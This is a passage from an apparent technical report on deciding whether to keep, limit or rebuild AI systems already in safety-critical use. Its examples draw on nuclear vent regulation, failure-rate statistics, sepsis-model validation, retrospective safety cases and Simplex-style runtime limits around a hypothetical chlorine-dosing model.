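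Britain has no fixed multiple for when a precaution's costs become "grossly" disproportionate to its benefits. In evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that costs might have to exceed benefits by a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for workers and 10 for high risks to the public. A precaution whose costs only slightly exceed its benefits would therefore still be compulsory.

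### The dispute over filtered vents

During the Fukushima Dai-ichi accident in March 2011, operators couldn't work the vents that would have relieved pressure inside the containment, the structure around a reactor that keeps radioactive material in. The United States had 31 reactors with containments of the types concerned, Mark I and Mark II. In March 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents for them on grounds of adequate protection, so the backfit rule didn't require it to show that the benefits justified the cost.

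That order left a harder problem unsolved, because opening a vent after a reactor core has melted can release radioactive material along with the pressure. In November 2012, NRC staff compared possible responses in NRC's *Evaluation of Options*. A vent able to work during a severe accident would cost about $2 million per reactor. Adding a filter would raise that to about $15 million, plus $1.1 million for upkeep. The staff also considered doing nothing more, or setting a performance standard and letting each plant decide how to meet it.

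To put a price on the benefits, they multiplied the harm avoided by the chance of an accident. The filter, for example, would reduce the expected radiation dose to people within 50 miles by 8.2 person-rem a year for each reactor. (A person-rem is a unit of dose added up across a population.) At $2,000 per person-rem, that is worth $16,400 a year. Over the 25 years that the average reactor had left, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, it comes to about $290,000. The staff added the avoided doses to workers and the avoided damage to property:

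| Per reactor, in millions of dollars | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| Benefit at the best-estimate accident rate | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Net result | −1.3 | −14.8 |
| Net result if accidents are ten times as likely | +5.7 | −2.7 |
| The same, with the value of avoided radiation doubled | +7.4 | +0.4 |

The best estimate was one core-damage accident in 50,000 years of reactor operation. Without the change in how the staff valued radiation, the filter would have paid for itself only if accidents were about twelve times as likely. Some in the industry also thought the filter would cost two or three times the staff's estimate.

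The staff recommended the filter anyway. They argued that these containments had a known weakness. An earlier study of one Mark I plant had put the chance of containment failure after a core melt at about 75%. They also had little confidence in the estimates of how often accidents happen and how much damage they do. One pessimistic simulation put the economic cost of a large release at $33 billion. Foreign practice also supported the recommendation. NRC staff slides for the commissioners listed 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, of which 13 had working filters and 25 more had commitments to install them.

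They could have tried to avoid the cost test by calling the filter necessary for adequate protection, but they didn't, and they warned against invoking adequate protection just because a proposal's costs exceed its benefits.

The commissioners were evidently uneasy about relying on arguments without numbers. According to an NRC memorandum, they asked the staff to list past cases in which such arguments had justified a change when the figures had not. Macfarlane (2013), who then chaired the Commission, told members of Congress that it had ordered the stronger vents for all 31 reactors on 19 March 2013 and sent filtering to a slower rule-making process. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group that wanted the filters, reported that the vote was 4–1 against ordering them immediately, with Macfarlane in the minority. The stronger vents had also failed the cost test at the best-estimate accident rate,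 so the commissioners can't have treated the arithmetic as decisive. But the vents failed by far less than the filters did, and could easily have passed at a higher accident rate.

By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, reported that a more detailed analysis found a lower rate of core damage from a long power failure than the generic figure used in 2012. The analysis also found that pumping in water from outside could protect the containment in a wide range of accidents, even without a filter. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2015 Commission Papers* dates the Commission's decision to 19 August. Senator Markey's office (2015), which condemned the decision, said the commissioners voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment on filters.

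Waiting produced a better estimate and, going by the staff's 2012 figures, saved the industry roughly $440 million across the 31 reactors. It also left people living near the reactors without the protection of filters while the analysis continued, and the delay would have looked reckless if one of those reactors had melted down in 2014. The delay was easier to defend because the Commission had ordered the cheaper protection first. An operator that can't yet tell whether an AI model needs rebuilding can also start with cheaper protections.

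### The sums for model B

The invented utility estimates that model B has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $20 million, which includes a monetary value for any illness. That is an expected loss of $0.4 million a year, or $4 million over ten years. The figures below leave out discounting.

| Over ten years, in millions of dollars | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss remaining |
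|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as it is | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Add limits | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Rebuild | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The limits remove 90% of the expected loss and the rebuild removes 95%. The rebuild costs $1.7 million more than the limits but avoids only another $0.2 million of expected loss. A manager who looked only at the rebuild could miss this and approve it, because both options are worth more than they cost.

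The rebuild would break even if the true chance of an accident were 8.5 times higher, at 17% a year. Model B's three years without an accident can't rule that out, since a model with that yearly chance would have the same record 57% of the time. The rebuild would also be worth the extra money at the original accident rate if the limits removed only about half of the expected loss instead of 90%. The utility should therefore test the limits before it debates the rebuild.

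The case for the limits themselves is much less sensitive. They save more than they cost as long as the yearly chance of an accident is above 1 in 225.

Under the American test, the limits would probably pass easily, while the small extra protection from the rebuild might not count as substantial. The result under the British test is less certain, because the rebuild's extra cost is 8.5 times its extra benefit. That would be grossly disproportionate if the threshold were 2 or 3, but not if it were 10, and the utility would have to argue about which threshold applies. If a regulator decided that adequate protection required the lower level of risk, the utility would have to reach that level regardless of this calculation, though it could look for a cheaper way than a rebuild.

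Expected losses also don't reflect how badly an accident would hurt a particular operator. A $20 million loss that a large company could absorb might bankrupt a small utility, so the utility could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

### Switching off until someone has shown it to be safe

A stricter policy would switch off every model that lacks assurance until the evidence is ready. This would remove each model's risk immediately, make compliance easy to inspect, and give suppliers a strong reason to produce the missing evidence. It would also stop people from becoming more reliant on the model while they wait.

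The weakness of switching a model off is that the service has to run some other way in the meantime. If staff at the invented utility set the chlorine by hand, switching off model B makes the water safer only if they would cause such an accident less than once in 50 years. If the limits work as estimated, the model would cause one only once in 500 years, and the staff would have to do better than that. Nobody knows whether they could, because the utility has no baseline.

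*Holding the egg* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) describes the same difficulty in fire safety. Researchers have shown that outsiders can interfere with the optical smoke detectors that protect airports and other large buildings, and can even suppress a real alarm. Removing the detectors would leave those buildings without early warning of a fire, so their managers keep relying on equipment they know is flawed. Oviedo-Trespalacios calls this "fragility without exit".

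The idea is sound, but operators could easily abuse it. Almost any manager can say that a system is too important to switch off, and the claim gets more convincing the longer nobody tests the alternative. An operator who makes this claim should have to show what happened when staff last ran the service without the model, or set a date to try it.

Blanket rules to keep every model or switch every model off therefore seem wrong. The utility can switch off Model C tomorrow if its supplier won't answer questions, because staff can still sort the alarms themselves, though more slowly. It should put temporary limits on Model B at once while operators practise dosing by hand. If no limit could reliably stop a dangerous dose, the utility should move to hand dosing as soon as staff can do it safely, even if that means more chemicals and overtime.

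### Who is responsible for an ageing system

The person making this decision often had no part in the original purchase. The treatment manager at the invented utility, for example, became responsible for model B long after other people had chosen and configured it.

Oviedo-Trespalacios describes this as an inherited burden and compares it to the Voyager spacecraft, launched in the 1970s. When one of them developed a memory fault, NASA's engineers had to work from fragmentary, decades-old documents and could not reach the hardware to repair it. A related problem is responsibility without authority. Doctors who use AI to support decisions remain accountable for what happens to the patient, although they can't change the model and may only partly understand it. The paper cites earlier work that calls such people a "liability sink" because they take the blame for a system they barely control.

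The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common these situations are. It also leaves designers, buyers, regulators and senior managers responsible. Its most practical implication for a retrofit is that the named owner of a decision needs the authority to act on it. If the treatment manager can't switch off model B or approve $0.8 million for limits, somebody who can should sign the decision and answer for it.

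An inspector should be able to read that decision in a one- or two-page record that gives the system's ranking and the reasons for it, the choice made, the alternatives and their estimated costs, the remaining risk, and the next review date. The inspector can then ask the named owner to show that they have the authority to switch the model off, and ask the night shift whom they would call to do it.

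## Gathering evidence for a system that never had a safety case

The hypothetical water utility has put temporary limits on model B but still can't show that the model is safe. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers normally write one before a new plant opens, but the utility has to write one for a model that has already been dosing the public's water for three years.

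### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. People tend to leave out the argument, handing the inspector a folder of test results and assuming it's obvious why the results matter.

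"Model B is safe" is too vague to test. The utility might instead claim that, when the river is between 4 and 22°C, all water reaching customers contains 0.5 to 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. That depends on smaller claims: the sensors read correctly, the model picks a suitable dose for those readings, and staff correct a bad dose in time. The claim about staff is needed because the whole plant has to be safe, not just the model. If the evidence covers only the summer, the utility has to either gather more or narrow the claim to summer and dose by hand in winter.

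The utility should list the ways model B could hurt someone before it tests anything or turns to the data the plant already has. The list would include too little chlorine, too much chlorine, and a dose based on an old forecast from model A. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a good reason to start with the hazards in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, because someone had missed or misjudged a hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

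### Recovering the documents

Much of the paperwork for a safety case should date from before installation, but most of it is missing for model B. The team can search the supplier's files, the contractor's emails, purchase records and old backups. It can also export the current settings from the server, then interview the people who installed the model and record what they remember.

A document written from memory three years later can be useful, but it is weaker evidence than one from the time. Each entry should carry a label, and anything reconstructed also needs its author, its date and the sources behind it. The invented utility's list might begin like this:

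| What the case needs | What the team found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Current version and settings | An export from the plant server | Original |
| Highest dose the model may set | The contractor's email from the week of installation | Original |
| Why model B uses model A's forecast | The contractor's explanation, three years later | Reconstructed |
| Water temperatures in the training data | A supplier's engineer recalls 4 to 22°C | Reconstructed |
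| Who approved the limits | Nothing | Unknown |

The team can test some of these memories. If model B's doses become erratic at 2°C or 25°C, the engineer is probably right about the training data, though steady doses wouldn't prove the engineer wrong. The worst mistake would be to write the missing hazard analysis now and file it as though it had guided the design, because the next engineer would think somebody had considered those risks before the model went live.

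### Replay, simulation and near misses

Engineers replay past operation by feeding logged sensor readings into a copy of model B that is disconnected from the pumps. They first check that the copy produces the same doses as the live model did. If it doesn't, they have the wrong version or have missed an input. A replay would have exposed the hidden link to model A's forecast.

The engineers then compare each dose with what the water turned out to need, which is difficult because the dose itself changed the water. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem for a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or made no difference, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.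 Similarly, when an operator at the utility overrode a dose, the engineers have to work out from the flow and the chlorine's decay what the model's own dose would have done. An error in that calculation could make a dangerous dose look harmless.

Three years of logs may contain very few of the events that matter most. In a simulation, engineers can freeze a chlorine sensor's reading, burst a water main, or cut off model A's forecast for a day during a storm. They should first check that the simulated plant reproduces some real days, including a bad one.

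Simulated stress tests can expose ways a system could fail, but they can't show how often it will fail. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests only if they choose the tests at random from the conditions the system will actually meet. A thousand simulated storms therefore can't show how often the system will fail on ordinary days.

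Near misses are easier to find than accidents because there are more of them. The plant's control system may have logged every dose that an operator set by hand. Shift notes, laboratory samples and customers' complaints can reveal some other near misses, and staff may remember more. For each near miss, the team should record what the model did, what the operator did, and whether the dose was too high or too low.

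This work also makes the system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when the systems stay in service throughout and some repairs are imperfect.

### What three clean years are worth

Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

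e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

At any higher rate, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a 95% confidence bound.

Model B has run for three years, or 26,280 hours, without a dangerous failure. Dividing 3 by 26,280 gives about 1.1 failures per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. The failure-free record shows only that the true rate is probably lower than that.

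Counting decisions gives a more impressive number but doesn't tighten the bound. Over roughly 315,000 doses, the same rule gives a bound of one failure in 105,000 doses. Model B sets about 105,000 doses a year, so the bound is still one failure a year.

A clean record alone is weak evidence that a system is safe. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four levels. For systems that run continuously, the least demanding level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and showing that from a clean record alone would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the highest would take 34,000 years. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* makes the general point that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice not tightly enough for systems such as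 aircraft electronics.

The utility can't use the record to choose between limits and a rebuild either. It would need 16 years without an accident to rule out a 17% yearly chance of one, the level at which the rebuild becomes worth its extra cost. The record is also consistent with a model so safe that even the cheap limits would cost more than they save.

The calculation also overstates the evidence for the model's safety because it treats every hour as an independent test. Two doses set five minutes apart are for almost the same water, and 26,280 hours may include only three or four severe storms. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor doubts that successive results are independent. In their example, as the record without failures grew longer, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rose and eventually fell. A very long run without failures may simply mean that conditions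 have stayed easy.

### "Proven in use"

Suppliers sometimes argue that a product's service record is enough evidence, a claim known as "proven in use". IEC 61508 allows such arguments for existing software. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) quotes a passage from the standard that describes them as particularly appropriate for operating systems, compilers and similar software. Many customers run such software in much the same way, whereas a dosing model depends heavily on the local river.

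A long record without failures can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls working for the US nuclear regulator on a company's claim that its software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Forty years on a single installation would only just meet the weakest level of IEC 61508. Combining records from many installations would give far more hours, and the invented utility could try this too. If twelve plants had each used model B for three years, their combined 36 years of operation would be enough for the weakest level.

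But the hours count only if the plants ran the same version in similar conditions. An update can introduce a fault that no earlier hour of operation could have revealed. A change in conditions can be just as bad. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* cites the Ariane rocket, whose engineers took software that was reliable in one setting and used it in another with no overlap in inputs. For model B, a new source of water could have a similar effect.

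Unrecorded failures weaken the claim. If staff record only half of all dangerous failures, the bound for model B doubles to two a year.

A clean record can also hide errors that operators quietly fixed. Suppose the team finds 14 occasions when staff overrode model B, and the replay suggests that two of the model's doses would otherwise have sent unsafe water to customers. Counting those as two failures in three years raises the 95% bound to 2.1 failures a year. Customers were safe partly because operators stepped in, so a utility that used this record to justify cutting the night shift would be removing a safeguard that the record depended on.

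### Adding what engineers already know

Because a clean record is such weak evidence, approving an aircraft also depends on what engineers know about how they designed and checked it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before testing, and updates it with the results.

Most engineers don't know enough to specify a full prior. They might be able to defend being 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but not a precise probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini and others at City, University of London have helped develop, requires only the part they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao,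 Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to systems that sometimes fail.

For a clean record, the calculation is short. Let θ be the engineers' starting confidence that the yearly chance of an accident is no more than a target, ε. Let p be the higher chance they want to rule out, and n the number of clean years. Their confidence that the true chance is below p is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

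The formula assumes that a model that meets the target only just meets it. It also assumes that a model that misses the target has a failure rate right at p, where a clean record would be least surprising. Here are the results for model B with a target of one accident in 500 years, if the utility wants to rule out a yearly chance of 17%:

| Starting confidence in the target | Confidence after three clean years | Clean years needed for 95% |
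|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 50% | 63% | 16 |
| 10% | 16% | 28 |

In the top row, three years of operation added only four percentage points. The other 90 came from the engineers' initial belief, so the result is only as reliable as their reasons for that belief.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on what proportion of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Failure-free simulation can add to that confidence. The team can't use model B's three clean years to justify the 90% and then count them again in the formula. With so few design documents, the team would struggle to defend even 50%. A simple mechanism that caps the dose would be a much better candidate, because engineers can check all of it.

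The same conservative method can make approval easier or harder, depending on the starting confidence in the system. Zhao and colleagues considered how far a self-driving car would have to travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as a human driver. The ordinary rule gives 275 million miles. The conservative method required 69 million miles with 90% starting confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million with 10%. Even with 99% confidence that a new version was no worse than the old one, it would need another 19 million miles.

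A single failure can greatly increase the evidence needed to regain confidence in a system, and an assessor with poor records may underestimate the increase. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew what type of failure had occurred, such as a missed danger or a false alarm, with assessors who knew only that something had failed. Before any failure, this difference didn't affect the result. In one example, a single failure followed about 900 billion failure-free decisions. The assessor who knew the type then needed roughly 10 trillion more failure-free decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as the assessor who didn't. With weaker prior evidence, no number would have been enough. These are worst cases with illustrative targets, but they show why the utility should record whether each bad dose was too high or too low.

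### A sepsis model that hospitals installed before independent tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

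In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The model scored 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

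At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients. Roughly seven of every eight patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said that hospitals tune the model before using it. It said a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, and that even in this set-up the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those 183 are about 7% of the patients with sepsis, the same share the researchers had presented as disappointingly small.

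The AUC covers every possible threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain why it was low, but a different definition of sepsis might. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which are an imprecise record of when the illness began.

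The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor could raise a patient's score by starting treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. The replay of model B could have the same problem if it used chlorine readings taken after an operator intervened.

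Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, where it beat the original at every site and threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at Mass General Brigham, which ran it without showing doctors the scores before deciding whether to use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a version not adapted to local patients, which Tufts Medicine ran in the same way.

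| Revised model | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Trained on local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUC for each visit | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUC for each prediction | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the reassuring scores for whole visits overstate how well the model works. To score a visit, researchers take the model's highest score shortly before sepsis began, but nobody on the ward knows when that will be. The revised model at Tufts gave 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by visit, and 24 when counted by prediction. Local training may explain why the other hospitals did better, though the studies also used different methods.

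At Mass General Brigham, the same sepsis predictions had an AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The hypothetical utility should therefore decide what counts as a dangerous dose before it looks at the results.

Independent testing seems to have been worth doing even though it came late. The revised model addressed several of the criticisms, although Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether it saved lives. They also report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study. Ideally they would have run both versions silently side by side, but they couldn't because the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care.

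### Writing the case after the decision

Safety-case methods designed for AI are fairly new. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and produced reusable templates for common problems, including how to judge a system when nobody knows the right answer. One approach is to argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaced, but they point out that nobody may ever have certified the older system. The invented utility also has no baseline for comparison.

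They also note that a supplier's updates can undermine a safety case that assumes the model won't change. For model C, the utility would do better to make claims about how staff check the model's advice. The templates should help a team notice what is missing, but the researchers illustrate them with a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from a chlorine pump.

A more basic objection is that a safety case written afterwards will defend a decision managers have already made. The utility has paid for model B, staff rely on it, and the people writing the case may be the ones who would look foolish if it failed. They can choose data from a period when the model performed well, or narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. A weak case might be worse than none, because it makes an untested system look approved.

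The objection is a good reason to distrust a late case, but not to skip it. The utility will keep making decisions about model B whether or not anyone writes down the reasons. A late case can also draw on real operating data, which the designer of a new plant doesn't have. Bloomfield and Rushby see an assurance case partly as a way for other people to challenge a decision. For that to work, the managers should write down in advance what result would make them switch to hand dosing, and someone who doesn't report to them should argue the other side. "We don't have enough evidence" must also be an acceptable conclusion.

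An inspector should ask for the dated safety case, the labelled documents, the replay results and the list of operator corrections. Tracing one claim back to the raw logs is also worthwhile. The inspector can also ask which evidence counted most against model B and what the utility changed in response.

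## Putting limits around a model that cannot be changed

There will probably never be enough evidence to show that model B, which sets the chlorine dose at the invented water utility, is safe. The utility can't rewrite the model, because only the supplier has the code, but it can control what reaches the pumps. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions and outputs within which it may act. Runtime assurance enforces that envelope by having a simpler, trusted mechanism check the model during operation and take over when the model reaches a limit.

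### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Engineers disagree about whether they have to show that the model is safe, or only that the plant is. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that it is usually better to show that the plant is safe. Its example is a car with AI cruise control. The AI can misjudge the traffic without causing a crash if a separate function, built from radar and simple rules, brakes in time. The AI's mistakes then cause unnecessary braking, which is a reliability problem and much easier to tolerate.

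Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that trying to make an opaque model trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and typically produces little credible assurance. They would instead treat the model as an untrusted black box and put the checks outside it.

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, wants guarantees for the AI application itself, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations that might arise on a power grid. Dalrymple directs a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research agency. The programme's researchers want AI to produce narrow control software and a mathematical proof that the software will stay within set bounds. Engineers would write requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations, and a separate program would check the proof.

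Such a proof would hold only while the real grid matched the equations, so Dalrymple also wants operators to check continuously that it does. Both camps therefore end up monitoring the plant. The bigger drawback for a retrofit is that the proof comes with new software, so the utility would have to replace model B to benefit from it.

External checks are weak where a job has no simple check. It is easy to confirm that a list is in alphabetical order, even if a very complicated program sorted it, or to compare a chlorine reading with a limit. But no short program can detect from a camera image of a railway line that an AI has missed a person on the track. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and they want it to differ from the model it checks. Even then, two models trained on similar images could miss the same person.

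Sometimes an operator can avoid the problem with different equipment. Winther and Fredriksen, for example, suggest keeping a car in its lane with a cable under the road, which a simple sensor can follow. Otherwise, the operator still needs evidence about the model itself. The case for safe use is therefore strong for model B, whose worst errors show up as a number, and weaker for model C, whose advice on alarms can't be checked with a simple test.

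### Simple limits and how they fail

An output limit caps the dose that model B can set, and a rate limit caps how much the dose can change from one decision to the next. Both are cheap, and engineers can check them completely, but a wrong dose can still fall within them. A rate limit can also cause harm by delaying a needed increase, for example when a storm washes dirt into the river and the water suddenly needs much more chlorine.

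Trimming each output to the nearest permitted value can also fail because, as *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) shows, a controller can stay within its limits for a while and then have no permitted action left. Model A could run the pumps so that the tanks fall a little each hour, until nothing could refill them before the morning peak. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a trimming layer in a power system where the largest voltage violation was about 1% of the normal value. That was within the accepted 5% band, but the layer couldn't guarantee that the voltage would stay there without a fallback.

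A better limit for the tanks is based on how long staff need to respond. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, studied pump schedules using records from a German water supplier. In normal operation, the tank had to hold enough water to last an hour if the pumps failed. Less than 45 minutes' worth counted as an emergency. Both levels assumed demand equal to the average of the worst 5% of forecast scenarios. The limit therefore changes with demand, and might be 400 cubic metres before breakfast but only 80 at three in the morning. The best schedule cut costs by up to 9% compared with one that ignored electricity prices, but it increased risk by a controlled amount. Tighter limits would reduce that saving.

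An interlock is a separate device that blocks or stops equipment when it detects a dangerous condition. It should work even if the model's computer has crashed. The usual problems are that nobody has tested it for years, or that a technician bypassed it during maintenance and forgot to restore it. Stopping a machine can also be unsafe. If an interlock only cuts power to a water plant's chlorine pump, customers get untreated water, so the plant needs a safe way to keep running. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) describes an equivalent for traffic lights, which can fall back to a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

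In advisory-only use, the model recommends and a person acts. This works well for decisions that are rare or slow. But an operator who spent a minute approving each of model B's 288 daily doses would need almost five hours a day, and would soon stop reading them.

A one-way data link lets readings leave the plant's network but lets nothing back in. It suits a model that only needs to receive readings, such as one that predicts when a pump will wear out. It is awkward for model A, whose forecast has to return to the plant to set the pumps. The utility could have staff enter the forecast by hand, or build a narrow return channel that accepts only 24 hourly figures within a plausible range. Neither would stop a forecast that is plausible but wrong.

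Detectors of unfamiliar input compare current conditions with those in the model's training data. For model B, the simplest detector would flag river temperatures outside the 4 to 22°C range that the supplier's engineer remembers from that data. A more careful one would also flag odd combinations, such as summer temperatures with winter flows. But these detectors can flag harmless conditions and miss dangerous ones. For example, they would never flag a broken sensor that always shows a normal reading.

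### Simplex, step by step

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation, which makes it well suited to retrofitting.

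The first part is a trusted controller. At the invented utility, this could be a few lines of code that multiply the measured water flow by a fixed dose. It would waste some chemicals and adapt poorly to changes in the river, but engineers could examine all of it. It would run until staff took manual control or restored model B.

Next, engineers work out the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the trusted controller can still prevent harm. It is usually smaller than the safe region. Suppose chlorine in the water leaving the plant must stay below a hard ceiling of 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), well above the 0.5 to 2 mg/L that the utility wants at the tap. At 3.8 mg/L the water is still safe. But if chlorine is rising at its maximum rate of 0.05 mg/L a minute, it will reach the ceiling in four minutes, and no controller can react that quickly.

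The third part is a monitor with a switching rule. It hands control to the trusted controller while the plant is still inside the recoverable region:

switch point = limit − (fastest rise × time to detect and correct)

Detection and correction take up to ten minutes at the utility. The monitor checks every five minutes, the water takes two minutes to reach the sensor, and the chlorine keeps rising for three minutes after the dose falls. Chlorine can rise by 0.5 mg/L in ten minutes, so the switch point is 3.5 mg/L. Waiting until 4.0 mg/L would let it reach 4.5 mg/L before the correction took effect.

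| Assumption | Rise before correction (mg/L) | Switch point (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Monitor checks every minute | 0.30 | 3.70 |
| Chlorine can rise by 0.08 a minute | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Staff do the detecting and correcting, in 65 minutes | 3.25 | 0.75 |

The last row uses the staff response time from the earlier ranking of the models. With a switch point of 0.75 mg/L, staff would be intervening during ordinary operation, so this job needs an automatic monitor. The original figures also include no margin for error. If the sensor can read 0.1 mg/L too low, the switch point should be 3.4 mg/L. The monitor also needs a lower limit, because too little chlorine can make people ill.

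Engineers can make the recoverable region more precise by calculating it for current conditions, though this takes more computing time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, and a decision was due every 50 milliseconds. A chlorine plant has minutes to spare, so the utility could easily recalculate its switch point as the flow changes.

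A more mathematical method uses a barrier certificate. This function of the plant's condition is negative in safe starting conditions and positive in unsafe ones, and it cannot rise through zero while the trusted controller is running. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derived switching rules automatically from such a function. The rules kept a small power network safe even when an attacker interfered with its neural controller.

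The utility also has to decide when to switch back. If model B regained control as soon as the chlorine fell to 3.49, the two controllers might keep alternating. A lower return point, say 3.0, would prevent this. Somebody should also find out what went wrong before model B regains control. Caution can reduce performance here too. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot stayed under its safe controller for 12.45 seconds after a switch and travelled more slowly on average.

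Operators of some plants, including nuclear reactors, already have an independent safety system and mainly need to show that the AI can't interfere with it. The utility has no such system. In that situation, Winther and Fredriksen would have it show that:

1. the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe;
2. the trusted controller can then keep the plant safe;
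3. neither the model nor the monitor can make the trusted controller fail.

They consider this realistic for many plants, depending on how fast conditions can change. They also assume the old control logic still exists. If the upgrade that installed model B deleted it, the utility has to write and test a new trusted controller.

### The cost of false alarms

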